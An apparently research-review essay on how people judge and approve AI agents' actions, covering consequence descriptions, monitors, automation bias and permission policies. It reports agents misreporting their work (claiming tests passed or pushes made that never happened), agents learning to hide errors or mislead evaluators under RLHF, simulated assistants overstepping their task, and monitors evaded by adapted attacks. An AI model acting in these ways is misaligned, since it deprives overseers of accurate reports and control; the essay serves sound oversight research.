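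Warnings are easier to add than statements of consequences. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of warning in an experiment with 303 people. Attackers used hidden instructions or tampered tools to mislead the agent each person was working with. With a notice at the start, 8.6% of people noticed something unusual. This rose to 20.0% with a reminder beside every reply, and to 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output looked suspicious. All nine tasks contained an attack, so the increases could reflect better detection or just more general suspicion. The test was harder than the ledger's, because people were trying to finish a job and nobody had told them to look for bad requests.

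*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares approval of every action with automatic review and with rules that users set beforehand. It doesn't compare different descriptions of the same action.

The evidence on coding agents is even thinner. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, and found no earlier study of how developers decide on individual requests from these agents. They recommend making consequential actions easier to review and showing more clearly whether they can be undone. They base this on what practitioners reported about their own decisions, not on a test of how accurate those decisions were.

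## When the description of the consequence is wrong

Everyone in the ledger study read true statements. In ordinary use, a program has to write each statement and will sometimes get one wrong. Suppose the programmer whose agent proposes to clear out old log files sees "Delete 340 log files left by old test runs", but two of the 340 are payment records. The programmer could judge the deletion correctly as described, approve it, and lose the records.

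A description of an action's consequences can be wrong because it includes a harm the action would not cause or omits one it would. The first error may lead the reviewer to deny useful work. The second makes a dangerous action look harmless, so a reviewer who relies on the description will approve it about as often as they approve harmless actions.

How often this happens depends largely on what the statement's author can see:

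| Author | Works from | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that proposes the action | Its instructions, its plan and the results of earlier steps | An independent view of its own mistakes |
| A second model | The command and whatever files it receives | Other files, and the state of the computer when the command runs |
| A classifier of tools | Each tool's name, description and list of inputs | The tool's code, and the arguments of the particular call |
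| A monitor | Recorded tool calls, their arguments and the history of files | Anything outside its records |

### The agent's own account

In Claude Code, the same model writes a shell command and the short description that appears above it. If the model treats `~` as an ordinary folder name, both will contain the mistake. A brief literature search found no measurement of how accurate these descriptions are. The closest substitute is research on how agents describe finished work.

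Coding agents often submit a finished change as a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into a project, with a description for reviewers. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored how well the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests from five agents matched the code. For example, a description that mentions tests should come with changes to test files. They found a clear mismatch in 406 (1.7%). On 600 pull requests that they labelled by hand, the score identified 55% of the mismatches, and 26% of the pull requests it flagged had no mismatch. Correcting for both kinds of error would put the true share at roughly 2.4%, though the 600 were not a random sample. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions generally match their edits.

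Gong and colleagues classified by hand 432 descriptions that partly or wholly failed to match the agent's changes. The most common fault, found in 45.4% of them, was claiming changes that the agent hadn't made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, which is the more dangerous fault in an approval prompt.

Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the clearly mismatched pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the others. This gap may overstate how well people catch wrong descriptions, because 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests came from one agent, GitHub Copilot, and reviewers accepted just 3.4% of those. Many may have been unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". For the other four agents, the paper's figures imply acceptance rates of about 62% for mismatched pull requests and 82% for the rest.

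An agent's summary of a whole session leaves out much more. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final messages with logs of their tool calls in 5,851 sessions that developers recorded in their own projects. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical final message made four claims. On average, the message referred to 9.4% of the actions. Much of this omission is harmless, because most users wouldn't want a list of 59 steps. The percentage is also based on actions from the entire session, but if a user made several requests, the final message may have covered only the last one.

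The direction of the errors matters more for approvals. Agents abandoned about 28% of the steps they had planned, and the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log (a rank correlation of 0.55). When agents kept to their plans, their reports tended to match the log. This measure compares only the order of six broad types of action, so it can't show that any particular sentence is false. The researchers also checked some claims by hand and found some that were clearly false. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files, and another reported pushing changes to a server when the log contained no such command. These reports went wrong by describing what the agent had intended to do, and an agent that describes an action before taking it can base its description only on its intention.

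### A second model as the explainer

A second model that did not make the plan can read the command and explain it. *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (2026) cites one of the earliest evaluations of such explanations, in which 67.2% were correct. They came from Codex, which was then an OpenAI model for writing code, not today's coding agent of the same name. Newer models appear to do better. In *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025), four security trainers rated 90% of a model's explanations accurate. In *Explaining GitHub Actions Failures with Large Language Models* (2025), more than 80% of developers' ratings agreed that explanations of failed automated runs were correct, but these ratings measure how correct the explanations seemed to the developers. None of the explanations in these studies were of a command awaiting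 approval.

A second model can also check a description that something else has written, and here the wording of the question makes a large difference. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, studied tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which programs called servers offer tools with written descriptions. They had a model compare each description with the tool's code. On 400 tools that people had also checked, their reported rates correspond to these counts:

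| Question put to the model | Mismatches caught | Accurate descriptions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Is the description consistent with the code? | 93 of 197 (47%) | 4 of 203 (2%) |
| Is the description inconsistent with the code? | 197 of 197 (100%) | 53 of 203 (26%) |
| Both questions, then a third prompt to settle disagreements | 192 of 197 (97%) | 8 of 203 (4%) |

The checker probably catches less than 97% of mismatches in ordinary use. Shi and colleagues' sample of 400 tools had 200 that the checker had flagged and 200 that it had passed, but in the full collection it passed about eight tools for every one it flagged. Five of the 200 passed tools were mismatched. If that rate holds across the full collection, the checker missed about 380 mismatches and caught about 1,830, or 83%. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only five cases.

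Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a similar problem when a model judged whether agents' claims matched their logs. They checked 99 of its verdicts by hand and found support in the log for 36 of the claims. The model had accepted 66, including 37 of the 63 that they rejected. They chose the 99 to cover the model's different verdicts, so these aren't overall error rates, but the model was clearly lenient. A model that only has to confirm an agent's account may miss most of the errors.

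### Labels for whole tools

Labeling each tool once takes less work than describing every call. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tests a language model that reads a tool's name, description and list of inputs and assigns labels such as "send", "delete" or "spend". A user's rule, such as "never delete", then applies to every tool labeled "delete".

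Three people labelled 120 tools from the same information. Twenty of the tools were used to refine the classifier's instructions, and the other 100 to test it. The classifier's action labels matched the human ones exactly for 69.0% of the 100 test tools. It got the main action right for 90.0%, so many of its errors involved a tool's secondary actions. Its labels for sensitive data matched for 77.8%, and its labels for whether a tool affects other people, money or the physical world matched for 86.9%. On all 120 tools, the classifier got the full set of action labels right for 72.5%, compared with 43.3% for keyword matching.

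In a simulation, "never" rules based on these labels failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user helped only a little, because the classifier was usually confident even when it was wrong. Referral cut the share of missed tools from 14% to 11% but raised the share with unnecessary prompts from 4% to 7%. When the classifier labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels on different runs, while the labels for ten clear tools never changed. The 120 tools deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes ones, so error rates may be lower for an ordinary collection.

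In other ways, the figures overstate accuracy. A label describes what a tool can do, not what a particular call will do, so an email to a colleague and an email to a stranger both count as "send". Because the human labels came from the tools' own descriptions, a classifier could agree with them perfectly and still be wrong about a tool whose description is false.

Shi and colleagues flagged such descriptions in 1,907 of 19,200 tools (9.9%), and 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool. The most frequent problem was a tool that did less than its description promised, which is annoying but seldom dangerous. For about a quarter of the flagged tools, or 2.5% of all tools, the main problem was side effects that the description didn't mention. Their example is a weather tool that also stores the city a user asks about and reports the query to an analytics service. The user might be happy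 to allow that, but an approval prompt based on the description wouldn't mention it.

A description can also be true but leave out too much for a reader to judge the action. *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications* (Wen, 2026) examined 878 cybersecurity "skills", which are packages of instructions and sometimes scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Of these, 92.1% named the inputs or tools involved, 63.0% named the output, 51.4% mentioned any limits, and 19.0% gave an example. Only 2.3% had all four. Wen counted headings and phrases, so these figures don't measure what readers understand. In a closer look at six skills, five lacked a concrete example, and a reader typically had to open their scripts to learn what to type or what the output would contain.

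### A monitor that records what happened

In a test separate from their user study, Hossain and colleagues ran the ledger's monitor, which works from recorded events, on 120 proposed actions that broke the user's restrictions and 120 that didn't. It raised an alert for 107 of the violations, missed seven, and returned "unknown" for six because it lacked evidence. Counting the unknowns as misses, its recall (the share of violations it caught) was 89.2%. It raised five false alerts, so its precision (the share of alerts that were right) was 95.5%. That precision depends on half of the actions being violations. If only one action in a hundred were a violation, the same error rates would produce between four and five false alerts for every true one.

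The monitor caught 38 of 40 violations that were visible in a single call. For cumulative violations, which depend on earlier steps, it needed good records:

| Test condition | Cumulative violations caught, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Complete records | 69 (86.2%) |
| Attacks adapted to evade the monitor | 60 (75.0%) |
| Incomplete records | 51 (63.8%) |
| No links between files and their sources | 48 (60.0%) |
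| No memory of earlier steps | 16 (20.0%) |

These cases came from 24 scenarios with five scripted variants each, so they provide less evidence than 240 unrelated cases would.

Combining the monitor's errors with the user study gives a rough idea of their effect. People with the ledger approved 24.2% of malicious requests when the statement was right, and 85.8% of harmless requests. Suppose they would approve a violation that the monitor missed as readily as a harmless request. The overall unsafe approval rate would then be:

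0.892 × 24.2% + 0.108 × 85.8% ≈ 31%

That would remove most of the ledger's advantage over the time-ordered log, since people using the log approved 32.5%. For cumulative violations with incomplete records, the same calculation gives about 49%, compared with 36% for people who had a complete log. People with an incomplete log would presumably have done worse. The assumption is pessimistic, because people with the ledger also see the original restriction and the history, and might notice what the monitor missed. The ledger also shows missing evidence as a gap, so an "unknown" doesn't have to look like a harmless request.

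A trial run like Caper's avoids some of these errors by recording a command's effects instead of inferring them, but it can't record effects that don't appear during the run.

### Whether people notice

A brief search found no test of deliberately wrong consequence statements on people approving agents' actions, so the evidence comes from other tasks.

Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but incorrect summary could cause automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of looking for information oneself. They cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, among other work. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, describes two resulting kinds of error. People make omission errors when they miss a problem because the automation didn't flag it, and commission errors when they follow automated advice that is wrong. For example, a reviewer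 makes an omission error by approving a deletion because its description doesn't mention that it would erase payment records.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants prescribed medicines using software that raised alerts. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, but incorrect software increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, people missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than people without the software. This is worrying for consequence statements because it suggests that an incomplete warning system can leave people less careful than they would be with no system.

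Expertise helps people resist wrong advice, but it may not help enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

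People who know they are supposed to check for errors still miss many of them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's judgements of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the judgements. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct judgements, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 51% of the false positives but only 40% of the false negatives, where the system had missed something.

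The closest evidence from agents comes from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, who also tried three ways of summarising a web agent's work. The summaries followed the agent's own record even where that record was wrong. Twelve people judged whether the agent's final answers were correct. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. They recognised 83% to 100% of the right answers. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. The tasks differed between designs, so the ranking is uncertain, and not every wrong answer involved a false record. In an earlier study by the same team, however, one participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart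 held only two.

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them much more accurate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how a model would answer follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanation of its first answer raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy went from 61.4% to 63.4%.

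### The cost of checking

People may accept wrong advice because checking it is too much work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

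Highlighting the suggested route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which took the most effort to solve alone, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Listing the same route in words ("left, up, right") did no better than giving no explanation, because people still had to trace it through the maze. When the display turned the route blue after it crossed a wall, overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw that version. A larger payment for each correct answer also reduced overreliance.

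This account can be put as a rough rule. A person has reason to check a statement when

p × q × L > C

where p is the chance that the statement is wrong, q is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss from acting on it, and C is the cost of checking. If one statement in a hundred is wrong, a check finds half of the errors, and a mistake costs ten hours of work, a check saves three minutes on average. A ten-minute check isn't worth making, but a thirty-second one is. If only one statement in a thousand is wrong, the average saving falls to 18 seconds, and even the thirty-second check no longer pays. More accurate descriptions can therefore lead people to catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

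In the maze experiments, people could also see the error in the explanation itself, because every wrong route visibly crossed a wall. A wrong consequence statement may show no visible error, as with "Delete 340 log files left by old test runs." If the programmer also saw a list of the files, with those outside the test folder marked, they could find the payment records in seconds. The list has to come from the file system or an independent recorder, because an agent that overlooked the records when writing the sentence could overlook them again when writing the list. The harness must also run exactly what the programmer reviewed, since Hossain and colleagues cite work showing that the action a person approves can differ from the one that runs.

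## Checking an agent's work by its result

In several experiments, people checking finished work did poorly because the part of the result they looked at was right and another part was wrong. If people judge outcomes better than code, they should have done well, since a finished result ought to be the easiest consequence to judge. When an agent has already changed the code to fix failing tests, for example, the programmer can see whether the tests pass and doesn't have to predict what the changes will do or rely on a description of them. These experiments are only indirect evidence of how well people judge proposed actions, because the participants weren't approving tool calls.

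### Programs that passed their checks

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. The researchers controlled the agent's output so that two of the functions were correct and two contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment pointing out the problem. The other two contained a silent defect, which is an error in finished work that the visible checks do not reveal.

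Participants had to get each function to pass the checks before submitting it, and the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, ask the agent questions and reopen the full list of requirements.

They found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The rate varied widely between tasks:

| What the function should do | Silent defect | A test that exposes it | Fixed |
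|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times in a room | Also merges back-to-back classes | One class starts exactly when another ends | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | One person attends two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading listed, not the latest | Two readings in the wrong order | 4 of 12 |
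| Put a waiting list in order | Keeps a person's first request listed, not the earliest | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats `HIIT` and `hiit` as different | The same tag in capitals and small letters | 6 of 12 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |

The rates range from 8% to 75%, so the overall 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Some of the errors in the table take little programming knowledge to recognize once they are visible. For example, anyone can see that a member who paid $50 and got $50 back should not have a total of $50.

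People rarely knew when they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was 4.08 even for the class times, where only one person in twelve fixed the defect.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more informative. Sixteen people fixed one of their two silent defects and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher (out of 5) for the one they fixed. These ratings were useful only for comparing one person's tasks with each other, because people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than others.

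Even though participants could run the program and see its output, more skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no clear difference.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went to repairing the program, so these figures don't show that slower checking would have caught more defects. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for the correct programs, so readers can't calculate d′ or tell how much of the detection came from general suspicion.

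### Where the checking stopped

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each of the 71 attempts got:

| Stage | Attempts that reached it |
|---|---|
| Passed the required checks | 71 |
| Did some further checking | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

(People fixed two more defects by other routes, which makes 28.)

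The largest loss came from the 23 attempts in which people used generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. For the function that totals charges, neither check would necessarily reveal the missing refunds. A more thoughtful test with a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal them either, because the program handled cancellations correctly.

Once people had produced a visibly wrong result, they recognised it in 30 of 35 attempts (86%). This supports a narrow version of the hypothesis, that people are good at judging a wrong consequence they can see. In 34 of the 43 misses, they never produced such a result. The recognition rate may be lower for an approval prompt, because someone who constructs the right test has usually thought of the risk already, while a reviewer who received the same evidence unasked might overlook it. The TiCoder experiment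 eases this concern somewhat, since the tool supplied the revealing inputs and correct answers rose from 40% to 84%.

After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. Participants then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects in the second round, up from 10 of 36 in the first. They did further checking about as often as before (92% and 91% of attempts), but their checks revealed the defect more often. When a check did so, they recognised what it meant in 19 of 20 cases, up from 11 of 15. Practice may explain the improvement, or participants may have realised that the experiment contained traps, which one gave as the reason for checking more thoroughly.

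### After a visible failure

A visible failure might make people more careful with the next result. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct program came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure briefly made people more alert and that a single success undid this. They call the evidence suggestive, since only six people contributed to the 9.1%.

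They also report that people fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round, which makes this explanation less convincing. If extra alertness had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, not dropped to 9%. Either a success after a failure makes people more complacent than they were to begin with, or those six people and their tasks were unusual. People fixed about 40% of all the silent defects that followed a visible failure, almost the same as the rate before one.

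### A reasonable process and a wrong answer

An agent that searches the web often returns an answer with no automatic check. People can look at how the agent reached the answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, people used a web-browsing agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. People couldn't tell this from the total alone. Only three noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price, and only two people noticed that.

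In the second study, described in the previous section, people recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they used a flowchart and 65% when they used a list of requirements and assumptions. A requirement is something that must be true of a correct answer, for example, that a ticket price is for a Friday. An assumption is something the agent decided that the request didn't specify, for example, that a museum membership doesn't cover guests.

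With the list, people also accepted all 12 right answers they saw, compared with 11 of 12 with the flowchart, so the list's advantage didn't come from making them suspicious of everything. But 39% and 65% are only 9 and 15 of 23 judgements, and chance alone would produce such a gap roughly one time in ten. People with the list also spent longer on the wrong answers (about nine minutes, compared with seven with the flowchart) and went back to the agent's full record more often, so the extra reading may have helped as much as the list did.

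People who accepted a wrong answer often cited the agent's reasonable-looking process. Such a process is weak evidence that the answer is right, because the agent can still carry out one step badly. In the first study, the agent had to find every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and its usual mistake was not scrolling down to the appetisers. "Search the site and list the recipes" would describe both the complete search and the incomplete one.

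The third study made a fairer comparison by balancing the tasks between displays. Each participant judged four answers using only the agent's record and screenshots, and four using the new display, which added requirements, assumptions and links to the relevant parts of the record. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Record alone | New display | Effect size g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
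| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

(Here g is the difference in standard deviations, adjusted for small samples.)

The paper's averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Accuracy rose slightly with the new display only because people wrongly rejected two fewer right answers. The new display seems to have helped people find errors faster without helping them find more. The second study compared the list with a flowchart, not with the full record, so this result doesn't contradict it, but it does make the list's advantage there less certain.

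The green check marks beside completed requirements may have caused the rise in confidence. They were based on the agent's own record, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met also got a check mark. A reviewer may mistake the check marks for the result of an independent inspection.

### When looking right earns the reward

The errors discussed so far were accidents or were planted by researchers. More generally, judging agents by results can train them to produce results that look good. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. If people see only part of each outcome, they reward how that part looks.

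Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, put this into mathematics. Let G(s) be the true value of a course of events s, and O(s) the part that the judge sees. The judge doesn't know s, but considers each possible course of events s′ and gives it a probability B(s′ | O(s)). Feedback then rewards the value that the judge expects:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over every s′

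Their main example is an agent that installs software while the judge reads a log. The agent can add `2> /dev/null` to its command, which discards any error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that a failed installation is worth −2 if the error is visible and −5 if it is hidden, and that not attempting the installation is worth 0. A judge who sees no message assigns probability p to a hidden failure and 1 − p to no attempt, and so values the empty log at −5p. If p is below 0.4, this is better than −2, so the judge rewards hiding the error even though a hidden failure is the worst of the three outcomes.

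The opposite problem arises when the judge is too suspicious of a successful installation that leaves no message. The agent then learns to fill the log with unnecessary detail to prove that it did the work.

Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that ideal training on this feedback leads to at least one of them when the behaviour that looks best to the judge differs from the behaviour that is best. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the judge. It does not show how often this happens in practice, and it concerns training rather than individual approvals.

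Developers could try to correct for what the judge can't see. In three of four simulated cases where ordinary training chose the wrong behaviour, training with this correction chose the best one. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors. A successful installation produces the same log with or without `2> /dev/null`, so developers can't learn from any amount of feedback on logs which of the two the judge would prefer.

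Later work has found the correction difficult to apply. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes treating feedback as a rating of what the judge believes happened. It cites a simulated robot hand that people rated well because, on video, it seemed to grasp a ball when it was only in front of it. But it says developers can't realistically model people's beliefs precisely. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves, within its own model of training, that if an evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn, every sufficiently capable agent will learn to match the evaluator's judgments instead of the truth.

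The best-known experiment on this is disputed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models and then had people judge their answers. For programming, the training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Ten students then had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it and write their own tests. They accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs from the model before this training and 47.9% afterwards. For questions about a long text, where the rewards came from a scoring model trained for that task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

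The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass every test a student wrote, while the original model's typically failed the first. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, which led the students to rely more on tests.

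In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the original study's training. It had cut the texts so short that the model couldn't have worked out the right answer to 86% to 88% of the questions, and the scoring model wasn't given the text. When they supplied the full text and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% instead of leaving it flat. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the part with human judges.

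The programming result may be sounder. Training also truncated about a third of the programming problems, but in the LessWrong version of their critique, Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. In a reply on the same page, the original researchers argue that real evaluators also lack the time to check long texts and that many companies truncate text in training. A scoring model that rewards persuasive arguments about a text it has no access to is very close to the judge that Lang and colleagues describe, so the experiment illustrates their theory better than it measures how often ordinary training misleads people.

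One remedy is to ask for feedback only after the consequences are known. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings from simulated customers. When customers rated the conversation immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the usefulness of the advice fell below zero, meaning a customer would have done better to buy nothing. One assistant falsely claimed that two televisions had the resolution a customer needed. When customers rated the advice after seeing a simulated outcome of their purchase, satisfaction and usefulness rose together. Assistants trained on these later ratings also did better in an online study with people.

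This worked because the assistant's sales talk couldn't affect the outcome customers saw. But someone answering an approval prompt has to decide before the real outcome is known, so they need a trial run or a prediction instead.

### Requirements to compare the result with

These experiments suggest that people judge a result better when they see its requirements and assumptions than when they see a passing check or a plausible process, although the evidence is thin. All 71 silent defects came with a passing check, and several people said they accepted a wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable. People know what to look for when they have a list of requirements. Stated assumptions reveal choices that neither the request nor the answer shows, such as pricing a ticket for someone who lives outside the state.

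To check a result against the requirements, people need to connect a requirement to a case that would test it, and having the requirements available is not enough. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants could reopen the requirements at any time, but in 29 of the 71 attempts they did no further checking or only generic checking.

A statement of what the result must satisfy can also be wrong, and people are poor at noticing this when the statement is in code. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. If the incorrect assertions are treated as the dangerous items, d′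 is about 0.6 and the criterion is about 0.33, which means the programmers leaned towards accepting assertions.

In one example, a function had to check whether any two numbers in a list were closer than a given distance. The assertion was supposed to avoid comparing a number with itself, but it skipped every pair of equal numbers. For the list 3, 3, 8 and a distance of 1, it would reject the right answer. Only 17.6% of the people who saw this assertion recognised it was wrong.

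Plain-English explanations didn't improve accuracy overall. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, people were right 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.7% when they had no explanation. That difference could be chance, but people were also significantly more confident (in the statistical sense) with the incomplete explanations.

When Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud, assertions tended to be easier when people could compare them with the request one condition at a time. One person immediately noticed that an assertion had left out the requirement that all the numbers be whole. A list in the user's own terms allows this kind of comparison, but it can't show whether the result meets each requirement. For the function that totals charges, a reviewer would need to see the requirement "refunds reduce the total" beside a case that tests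 it: a charge of $50, a refund of $50 and a reported total of $50.

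## Deciding whether a known consequence is acceptable

Even when reviewers know exactly what an action will do, they must still decide whether to allow it. This should be the step that the person who made the request does best. The best evidence on it comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a study by Ting Yan in which participants didn't have to read commands or work out their effects.

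### Seven actions nobody asked for

In August 2026, Yan recruited American adults who did not work in software, and 113 remained after exclusions. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and planning. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's stated goals required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. Everyone saw the same short description of each action, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

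The groups differed in how they gave permission:

- 34 people allowed or denied every action.
- 44 people decided on ten actions, including all seven overreach actions. A language model had compared each action with the task beforehand and let the other eight through.
- 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and accessing private information. They then decided only on actions for which their rule was "ask". (Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.)

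People who decided on every action did not have to decipher them, but they blocked only 59.6% of the overreach, meaning actions they hadn't asked for. They allowed 94.1% of the required actions. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.8 and a criterion of about 0.7, which is a clear leaning towards approval.

Even that d′ overstates how well people distinguished required actions from overreach, because some required actions were very easy to approve, such as looking up the travel time to the airport. The second group faced a harder comparison because their only prompts for required actions were for the ride, a promotional email to throw away and a duplicate itinerary to delete, which more closely resemble the overreach. The paper's averages imply that they allowed 117 of 132 of these required actions (89%) and 142 of 308 overreach actions (46%), for a d′ of about 1.3.

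### What people let through

| Overreach action | Decided on every action | Decided on ten actions | Set rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88%) | 37 of 44 (84%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 (35%) | 16 of 44 (36%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
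| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) | 18 of 44 (41%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 44 (43%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 7 of 34 (21%) | 13 of 44 (30%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |
| All prompts for overreach | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |

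The cells show approvals out of the prompts people saw. The number of prompts varies in the last column because people who chose "never" or "allow" for a category got no prompts about it.

The task authorised none of these seven actions, yet approval in the first group ranged from 21% for the public post to 88% for the phone call. If people had decided only by whether they had asked for an action, they would have treated all seven alike. They seem instead to have approved actions that looked helpful and harmless, as the call does, whereas the post would let strangers know that someone is away from home. Yan didn't collect people's reasons, so this is an inference from the approval rates.

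Some people may not have noticed that an action was unrequested. The descriptions gave the consequence but didn't mention whether it was part of the task, and people in the first group spent about eight seconds on each decision. Before the day began, Yan had asked about similar actions and stated explicitly that they were unrequested, for example that the assistant would look through financial accounts "which you didn't ask it to open". People in the rules group later approved 24 of 56 prompts (43%) for kinds of overreach to which they had answered "never". They may have reconsidered when they saw the particular case, or they may have approved because the prompt didn't remind them that the action was unrequested.

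The information needed to spot the overreach was available. The language model that chose the second group's prompts had the task, the preceding scene and a neutral description of each action. It flagged all seven overreach actions and three of the eleven required ones. Its job was easier than the participants', though, because it only referred actions to a person, and a needless referral carried no penalty.

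### Knowing that something is unnecessary

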